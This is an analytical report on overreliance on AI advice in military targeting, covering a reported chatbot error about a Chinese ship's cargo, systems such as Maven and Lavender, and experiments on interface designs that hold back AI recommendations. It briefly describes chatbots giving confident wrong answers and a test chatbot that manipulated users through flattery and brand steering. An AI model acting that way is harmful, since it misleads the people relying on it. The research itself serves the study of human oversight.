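# Interface designs that make people question AI recommendations in military targeting: forced judgment, counter-arguments and missing evidence

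## What overreliance is, and where AI advice enters a targeting decision

Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems to help choose what to attack. This software gives a person information or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them, so its safety depends partly on whether they notice when it is wrong. Psychologists found in experiments on aircraft crews in the 1990s that people often fail to notice. Language models have made the problem more pressing because they can produce a confident, well-written answer to almost any question. Some designers have responded with interfaces that make users question a recommendation before accepting it.

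In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military with the finding that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

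An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, according to CNN's account as retold in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and answered that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report. Military decision-makers habitually treat documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

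So far the account rests on four people whom CNN has not named. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew of the mistake (TechRadar, *'It almost started a war'*). How officials caught the error is also unknown (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material they released does not independently confirm the failure (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

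### The steps of a targeting decision

US military doctrine, set out in Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*, separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. Staffs plan deliberate strikes hours or days ahead. A commander sets objectives, analysts develop and rank targets that would serve them, specialists work out which weapon would work and what harm it might cause to civilians, and the commander approves a list. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during operations and need a quick decision, so staffs follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

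The table below shows each step of that shorter sequence, how a language model could help, and who typically decides. Who may approve a strike depends on the operation and the civilian harm that planners expect.

| Step | What happens | What a language model could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or reports reveal a possible target | Summarise reports, flag an object or a person | An intelligence analyst, on whether to pursue it |
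| Fix | Staff establish what it is and where it is | Compare it with other data and recommend an identification | Analysts and targeting staff |
| Track | Sensors keep it in view | Suggest which drone or satellite to use | Operations staff |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, check legal and other limits, and estimate civilian harm | Rank targets, suggest a weapon, draft the case for a strike | The commander with authority to approve the strike, usually with a lawyer's advice |
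| Engage | A unit carries out the strike | Draft the order | The commander gives the order; the crew may break off if the target does not match it |
| Assess | Analysts judge the result | Summarise imagery, suggest a second strike | Analysts on the damage, the commander on striking again |

The commander's decision comes fourth, and it depends on what other people accepted at the find and fix steps. Once an analyst accepts a recommended identification, others treat it as a fact about the target, and the commander may never learn how much of it came from a machine. The case of the Chinese ship followed this pattern, although it involved a boarding rather than a strike. The ship was wrongly identified at the fix step, and the people planning the boarding received that identification as an established finding.

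The Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir, uses AI to speed up these early steps, particularly find and fix. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has followed Maven closely, reports that more than 179 data feeds now flow into it. She says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson says the process behind those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check.

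Her figures count targets processed, not targets struck. (Bloomberg put the number struck on the first day of the Iran war at 1,000, according to Keating.) They also leave out how many people reviewed the targets and for how long, which matters more for the quality of the review than the total. If, hypothetically, twenty reviewers each worked a twelve-hour shift, each target would get about fourteen minutes of one person's attention at 1,000 targets a day, and less than three at 5,000. A force could keep the time per target from falling by assigning five times as many reviewers, or by sending only a fraction of the processed targets to a person. In the second case, the software would choose which targets to send and nobody would review that choice.

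Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen. He could see little of why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience at second hand, and we can't tell whether he trusted the system too much without knowing how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. He was doing his job quickly and well if all of them were sound, but not if one in ten was a farmhouse.

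He may have had little to guide him either way. According to Outlook India, a source familiar with current military policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fratricide. Several officials added that there is no single set of standards for verifying what these systems produce.

AI advice can also enter a targeting decision from outside any targeting system. The analyst in the ship case used a chatbot, as many US military personnel now do. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar. A safeguard in Maven's interface would not help an analyst who asked a chatbot the same question.

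### Right and wrong advice, accepted and refused

Accepting an AI recommendation is a mistake if the recommendation is wrong. Researchers therefore sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person took it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts | The person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Appropriate reliance | Wrongful refusal (algorithm aversion, if the reason is that the advice came from a machine) |
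| **The recommendation is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance (overreliance, if the person could have judged better) | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and refusing it when it is wrong, which are two opposite corners of the table. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, in a case the person could have judged better. The analyst in the ship case had the reporting on the manifest and could, at least in principle, have checked the chatbot's answer against it. The officers further along had a document in a format they trusted, and the published accounts suggest they learned only later that AI had helped to write it. They acted on a false finding, but calling that overreliance on AI would stretch the term. Because they had no AI recommendation in front of them to question, an interface that prompted such questions could have protected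 them only by making the analyst think twice.

Algorithm aversion means refusing correct advice because it comes from a machine. Motives are hard to observe, so many studies count every refusal of correct advice as algorithm aversion. Such studies would include a reviewer who rejects a genuine target because the imagery is blurred, even if the reviewer has nothing against algorithms.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated output, and it is broader than overreliance. A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission, which belongs in the lower left corner of the table. A person who misses something because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission. The table does not include omissions because there was no recommendation to accept or refuse. Old data can cause them. A reviewer who sees no sign on the screen that a building's use has changed may never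 think to ask, and outdated data probably lay behind the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to Keating. Omissions limit what an interface can achieve by challenging recommendations, since there is nothing to challenge when the system flags nothing.

Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. For the analyst, that seems a fair guess, but nobody knows what the analyst checked. Keating is less convincing when he links the term to a paradox of automation, in which total errors fall while the human share of them rises. A rising human share is little evidence of deference. If automation cuts machine errors from 80 to 10 while people still make 20, the human share rises from 20% to 67% even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

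Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been officers who never question where their data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. Part of the reason may be fluency, meaning how easy a text is to understand, because readers can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In the ship case, the analyst's second use of AI made the finding look more professional but, as far as anyone has reported, added no evidence.

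### Why fewer wrongful acceptances can mean lower accuracy

If 90 of 100 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions and 10 wrongful acceptances. A 10% error rate is plausible. According to Keating, *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying Hamas targets, made errors as much as 10% of the time.

A more sceptical reviewer given the same recommendations might refuse 20 of them, including 6 of the wrong ones. Wrongful acceptances would fall from 10 to 4, but the reviewer would also refuse 14 good recommendations. With 76 correct acceptances and 6 correct refusals, total correct decisions would fall from 90 to 82.

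This sceptic did better than chance, catching 6 wrong recommendations when refusing 20 at random would catch 2 on average. But wrong recommendations are rare, so even a better-than-chance reviewer can refuse mostly right ones. Refusing a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision and refusing a right one removes one, so a reviewer who refuses *r* recommendations, *w* of them wrong, makes 90 + 2*w* − *r* correct decisions. That is more than 90 only if more than half of the refusals are of wrong recommendations, and only 30% of the sceptic's were.

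A design can therefore reduce wrongful acceptances while lowering accuracy, or raise accuracy while increasing wrongful acceptances. Which goal matters more depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful acceptance is *k* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the total harm is 10*k* for accepting everything and 4*k* + 14 for the sceptic's decisions, so the sceptic does better once *k* is above about 2.3. *k* is far higher than that if a wrongful acceptance kills a family and a wrongful refusal leaves an empty depot standing until tomorrow, but it could be below 1 if the refused target is a launcher about to fire on a city. Refusal often means sending a target back for another look, so the harm is mostly delay, which may be trivial in deliberate targeting but decisive in dynamic targeting.

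In general, a reviewer should refuse a recommendation when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 1, the reviewer should refuse only advice that is more likely wrong than right. With *k* at 9, the threshold drops to 10%, which is the average error rate in this example. A reviewer who can't tell good recommendations from bad would then do equally well by accepting them all or refusing them all.

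The proportion of bad advice also changes the result. The sceptic catches 60% of wrong recommendations and refuses about 16% of right ones. If those rates hold and 50 of the 100 recommendations are wrong, accepting everything gives 50 correct decisions and the sceptic makes about 72. The two approaches break even when about 21 recommendations in 100 are wrong. An experimenter who includes a lot of bad advice in a test may well find that a design raises accuracy, but the same design could lower it with a system that is right nine times out of ten.

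Public demands for better checking tend to focus only on the AI errors that get through. Warner, Reed and Coons wrote in their letter that strong standards should ensure that no intelligence product in circulation contains AI-generated errors, according to Gulf News. An agency could meet that demand by discarding every finding that involved AI, including the 90 good ones.

### Three families of design and the medical origin of forcing

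A judgment-first design withholds the recommendation until the person has recorded a judgment. A devil's-advocate design uses an interface or a role that produces arguments against the recommendation or the group's current view. An evidence display shows the evidence for and against several hypotheses and marks what is missing or out of date.

In the ship case, a judgment-first design would have hidden the chatbot's answer until the analyst had written down what the manifest reporting suggested. A devil's-advocate design would have given reasons to think the cargo was something else. An evidence display would have shown the nuclear explanation next to more ordinary ones and noted what nobody had yet confirmed. CNN's sources did not disclose enough to tell whether any of these designs would have changed the analyst's mind.

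Judgment-first design belongs to a larger class called cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in a procedure or interface that make a person think before accepting an answer. The term comes from medicine. In *Cognitive Forcing Strategies in Clinical Decisionmaking* (2003), the Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed such steps as a remedy for diagnostic error. He argued that many wrong diagnoses come from the way doctors think, and that more medical knowledge alone will not prevent them. A doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray tends to stop looking and can miss a second. A forcing strategy is a rule the doctor learns to apply at that moment, in this case to search for another fracture after finding the first.

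Human-computer interaction researchers later applied Croskerry's idea to AI advice. His strategies were mental habits that a tired doctor could skip, but software can block the next screen until the user complies. Croskerry was also worried about the doctor's own first impression, whereas a judgment-first design asks for the user's first impression and uses it to check the AI's recommendation. If that impression is poor, or the user keeps to it after seeing better advice, the design may replace one kind of error with another.

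## How far civilians and soldiers over-rely on AI advice

All three families of design are based on the premise that people often accept wrong AI recommendations. Experiments on civilians who use chatbots support this premise, but the few experiments on military personnel mostly do not. However, two of those three military experiments asked participants to check easier things than an intelligence analyst has to, and none used advice written by a language model.

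### Why a fluent explanation often fails to expose an error

Having the system give reasons for its recommendations, so that users can spot its mistakes, does not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. According to the same review, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found across five studies with 731 participants that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

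Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute over-reliance to how people weigh the effort of checking AI advice against what they stand to gain from it. People check when the effort is small relative to what is at stake.

A check is worth making for a reviewer only if *c* < *p* × *d* × *L*, where *c* is the effort of checking, *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the probability that a check would catch the error, and *L* is the reviewer's loss if the error got through. A reviewer who thinks 1 recommendation in 20 is wrong, and whose checks catch half of all errors, will check a recommendation only if the effort is less than a fortieth of that loss.

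A fluent explanation can lower the reviewer's estimate of *p* without changing *c*. Suppose a system flags a house because its owner's phone calls resemble those of a courier. A paragraph explaining this may be clear and persuasive, but the analyst can check it only by going back to the intercepts and redoing the work. If the system instead flags a truck because it matches one photographed at a depot last week, and shows the two pictures side by side, the analyst can check the match in seconds.

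*L* is the loss the reviewer feels, which may be much smaller than the loss to the people in the house. The reviewer, perhaps ten hours into a shift, still bears the whole effort of checking. Conscience and fear of an inquiry bring the felt loss closer to the actual one, but little stops *p* or *L* from shrinking if the reviewer never learns which recommendations were wrong.

### How often people follow a chatbot that is wrong

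In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania set out to measure over-reliance on AI advice in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each participant got seven short puzzles, all with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a moment's thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

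Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short, confident rationale. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model from 2024, but the model's own ability hardly matters because the experimenters scripted its mistakes.

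In the first study, participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three studies, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it in 73.2% of cases, overrode it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave call following the chatbot's wrong answers "cognitive surrender".

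Those percentages leave out every puzzle on which the participant never opened the chat. In the first study, participants followed the chatbot on about 42% of all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready (they opened the chat on 52.8% of these puzzles and followed the answer on 79.8% of those). Many would have made the same mistake unaided, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people tend to think of first. A separate group with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

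Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, a loss of nearly a third of the right answers that people would have given on their own. Overreliance in the strict sense is closer to that 14-point drop than to 80%.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0%, against 65.3% in the group without one, and it did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In the third study, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct, so a commander who asks an analyst "how sure are you?" would learn something from the reply, but the chatbot would have raised the analyst's confidence whether the answer was right or wrong.

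The second and third studies changed the conditions. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the other, some learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct one.

| Study and condition | Participants with the chatbot | Followed a wrong answer after opening the chat | Puzzles solved without the chatbot |
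|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 238 | 79.8% | 45.8% |
| Second study, no time limit | 257 | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 228 | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Third study, no reward | 212 | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 238 | 57.7% | 64.2% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. With the chatbot available, they solved 51.9% of the puzzles when there was no limit and 38.9% when there was one, though running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain some of the fall. Shaw and Nave nevertheless report that time pressure increased surrender, because their pooled analysis compares following the chatbot with correcting it, and correct overrides fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. Most of those lost corrections became failed ones. With less time to work out the right answer, the share of people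 who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points.

A smaller medical experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), did find more reliance on AI advice under time pressure. When its 28 participants had to hurry their assessments of pathology images, an index of their reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The index covers good advice as well as bad, so the rise could have been harmless.

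Reward and feedback had a much larger effect than the time limit. With both, the rate at which people followed wrong answers fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, and they followed right answers slightly more often. The cost-benefit account predicts this, since the payment raised the stakes and the feedback showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. But the same participants got both, so the study does not show which one mattered. Such feedback is scarce in targeting, where a wrong identification may never be discovered.

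People with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, were more likely to correct the chatbot when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its advice.

Shaw and Nave suggest that people surrender partly because a chatbot's answers are fluent and confident. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because the chatbot was fluent and confident in every condition. Other recent work does not test it either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that slipped in manipulations such as flattery or a push towards one brand. Participants who received no warnings followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them towards. Among all participants, including those who received warnings, 80% never flagged a manipulative turn. Poonsiriwong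 and colleagues also cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after talking to it for twenty minutes.

These acceptance rates are high, but some of the advice was surely good. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to give people the same wrong answer in polished and in plain prose and compare how many accept it. No one has yet done that with intelligence reports, so it is only a reasonable guess that good writing helped spread the false finding about the Chinese ship.

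### How military personnel responded to AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) is the closest military counterpart. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from a nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape.

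After five untimed practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and part of the picture was obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right. In the five harder rounds one feature could be completely hidden, so Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier ones, where participants could find the right answer by looking carefully.

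| AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% make overreliance look rarer than it was. Their denominators seem to include trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, right or wrong, which is close to the denominator of 516. The last row is a better guide because it comes from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted only to trials with wrong advice. On that measure, cadets followed wrong advice about one time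 in twelve, and the public between one time in six and one in five.

Even those rates include people whom the wrong advice could not have misled. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who had already misidentified the aircraft saw wrong advice that agreed with them. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, the rates among people who started with the right answer would be nearer 11% for cadets and 35% for the public. First answers may well have been less accurate under time pressure, which would make the rates even higher.

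The public's 52% is barely better than chance. Many of them may have switched answers because they were guessing and had nothing to lose by taking advice. The cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task may not explain it. Other differences between the groups might explain it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, and the cadets knew much more about AI. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way. Kahn and colleagues think that military education helps, but they accept that their comparison cannot prove it.

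Kahn and colleagues counted a response as algorithm aversion whenever someone received correct AI advice and did not change their answer, which seems to include everyone whose answer was already correct. About half of the cadets' trials, or 258, would have come with correct advice, and in 229 of them the cadet did not switch. In most of those 229, the cadet had probably identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change, so the figures don't mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but these counts cannot show that. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

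Some recommendations came with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, others with a note that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after the first note and 4.6% after the second, while the public responded almost the same way to both. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the notes had indicated how reliable the advice was, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong with either note. In the field, how well such trust is calibrated depends on the quality of the test report behind the note.

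Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. Israeli military personnel, however, were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to Shereshevsky (2026) in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The finding comes from two experiments on 2,015 personnel, for which Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the results in July 2026 as *Black Box Warfare*.

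Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on Schneier's post reports that the second experiment showed three points of source data with each strike scenario. They also report that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, which explaining the AI's reasoning would not change.

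Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations. His finding compares responses to two sources of advice, while overreliance depends on whether the advice was right. If officers approved 70% of strikes recommended by a person and 60% of the same strikes recommended by a machine, they would count as averse to the machine but might still approve most of its mistakes. Similarly, the extra information could have closed the gap by leading officers to approve more of the sound strikes, which would be an improvement, or by making them approve more strikes whether sound or not.

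Aversion to automation can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

An Australian experiment found no measurable response to AI, whether trust or distrust. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets and trainee officers in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each participant played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a gun, a phone or a camera, and the participant used a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the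 labels were wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly, even in the lower-resolution clips, where participants should have needed the most help. Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels might be inaccurate, and they think some may have decided to ignore them. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Even its most precise estimate is compatible with the labels having multiplied or divided the odds of a correct decision by 1.5.

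In both the American and the Australian experiment, participants could check the advice by looking at the picture in front of them, so the cost-benefit account predicts little overreliance. It predicts much more for an analyst using a chatbot's summary of signals intelligence, who would have to reread the original reports to find a mistake.

### The dispute over 20-second approvals

Reports from Gaza describe operators who were much less careful than these cadets. The best-known is *+972 Magazine*'s April 2024 account of the Lavender system. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by another of Schneier's readers, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Many operators reportedly came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Reviewing all 37,000 at that pace would take a little over 200 hours,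 compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

Kahn and colleagues think the account of operators with only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence level its commanders had chosen to accept as part of the rules of engagement. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE also emphasises rules and procedure, saying that commanders have the final word on targets and that the intelligence directorate works under written guidelines.

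Accounts of Gospel, another Israeli system, which proposes locations to strike, conflict in a similar way. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, media sources describe an analyst who merely confirms the target before it goes to a commander. The Israeli military describes a process aimed at a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. A match would be meaningful only if the analyst reached a recommendation independently, because an analyst who had already seen the system's answer could match it without checking anything.

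The two sides disagree as much about who was responsible as about how long the reviews took. An operator who approves a target in 20 seconds may be deferring to a machine, but may also be following an order to approve anything above a certain score, which would leave little to decide. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that the target officers apparently accepted a probability of 80%. If that was the probability that a person was a legitimate target, up to one in five approved targets could be wrong even if everyone followed the rules.

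Commanders also decided how many bystanders they would accept killing. According to a report in the NZ Herald, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military said the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, said it was about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member in the recent war.

An interface that makes operators think harder would help reduce deference to the AI, but it would do little about a threshold set by a commander. Legal debate has largely overlooked this difference. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* observes that the debate has concentrated on operators, particularly on how long they have to decide and what they know. The experiments do not settle the dispute either. They tested how individuals respond when they are free to reject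 AI advice, and their results are compatible with an organisation in which hardly anyone rejects it.

### Why the military results may not carry over

The West Point survey asked for ten decisions and took a median of 12 minutes. Cadets who finished it earned a little course credit. No participant was tired, had hundreds of targets left to review, or had a commander waiting for the answer. Those pressures could greatly increase overreliance, though that is still an inference. The participants also knew that researchers would look at their answers, which gave them a good reason to be careful.

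Cadets have little or no experience of the work. Serving analysts might do better because they know what a bad report looks like, or worse because they have so often seen the system be right. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, supports the second possibility. It found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. At West Point the advice was wrong about half the time. A system that is right nine times out of ten gives its users more reason to stop checking, so they could follow its rare mistakes well over 8.3% of the time.

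The West Point survey also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

The advice was simple. Cadets read a sentence identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy, the Australians saw labels on a video, and the Israelis used a replica of a targeting system that predates the chatbots now in military use. None of them had to assess several paragraphs of plausible argument from a language model. The Pennsylvania participants did read short reasons from a language model, and they followed wrong answers far more often than the cadets did.

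Ease of checking cannot explain that difference, because a puzzle about a bat and a ball also takes only seconds to check. Selection may explain part of it, since Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat when they wanted help, and people who want help are more likely to take it. The order of events may matter too. Those participants could ask the chatbot before giving the puzzle any thought, while the cadets had already committed to an answer and were reminded of it when asked whether they wanted to change it. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured their low rate under a judgment-first procedure, whereas the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" saw the machine's recommendation first.

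## Asking for a judgment before showing the recommendation

The survey by Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first protected the West Point cadets. Experiments on civilians come closer to measuring this. In the best known, designs that held back the AI's advice cut agreement with a wrong recommendation from 64% to a still-high 48%. A later attempt in psychiatry failed altogether.

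### Why the order could matter

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

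Unlike the number on the wheel, which had nothing to do with the United Nations, an AI recommendation usually carries information about the case, so it is sensible up to a point for analysts to shift their judgment towards it. But an analyst who has read "mobile launcher" beside a blurred image will look at the image with a launcher in mind, and can no longer find out how they would have interpreted it without the label.

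A judgment recorded beforehand preserves that information and also reveals disagreements, which help identify the system's errors. Suppose a system sorts vehicles into launchers and farm trucks and is right 90% of the time, an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree on about 26: 18 in which the analyst is wrong and 8 in which the system is wrong. The system is wrong in 31% of the disagreements but in only 2 of the 74 cases on which they agree (about 3%). An analyst with time to recheck about a quarter of the cases should recheck the disagreements, because they contain 8 of the system's 10 errors.

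Now suppose the analyst sees the recommendation first and accepts half of the errors they would have caught alone. Only 4 of the 10 errors then produce a disagreement. The other 6 go forward as recommendations the analyst agreed with.

The arithmetic depends on the analyst and the AI making unrelated mistakes. A tarpaulin over a long load may look like a launcher to both, and their agreement will then seem to confirm the error. Recording the analyst's view first does not help with mistakes they share.

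### Four ways of holding advice back

Designers have tried four main variants. Only the first, in which the user judges and then revises, is strictly a judgment-first design. The other three also leave room for the user to think, but they don't record whether the user does.

| Variant | What happens | Example in targeting | How a user can avoid thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, then revise | The user enters an answer, sees the recommendation, and may change the answer | An analyst enters "farm truck" before the software displays "launcher" | Enter anything |
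| Fixed delay | The case appears at once and the recommendation some seconds later | The image stays unlabelled for 30 seconds | Look away until the label appears |
| Advice on request | The recommendation appears only if the user asks | The label appears when the analyst clicks a button | Click every time |
| Partial explanation | The recommendation appears at once, with only some of the reasons | The software outlines part of the vehicle but does not say what that part suggests | Accept without working out the rest |

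Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three variants. They expected that people who had already answered would be curious about why the AI disagreed, and that people made to wait would form a hypothesis in the meantime and then check the AI's explanation against it. They let people request advice because unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first idea can provoke resistance, and people who ask for advice may be more willing to listen.

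Showing advice only on request is a weak safeguard on its own. Shaw and Nave's participants could also choose whether to ask for advice, and when the advice they requested was wrong, they still followed it most of the time. Every military chatbot that waits for a question already provides advice this way.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues analysed answers from 199 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and, for each meal, had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. They picked each from a list of about ten items, so a random guess would find the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and the right pair about 1% of the time.

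Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block and a practice question at the start of both. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would fail. It was right on 75% of the questions and gave each participant six wrong suggestions. In those six, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing the one with the second most, which had few. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a participant could catch the error by noticing, for example, that the rice in the photograph was missing from the list.

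One interface had no AI. Two showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four possible replacements; one of these also showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. The three forcing interfaces used the same explanation but did not show it immediately. In one, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the last, they clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion.

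The table pools the two interfaces that showed an explanation immediately, and the three forcing interfaces.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| A different wrong ingredient, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
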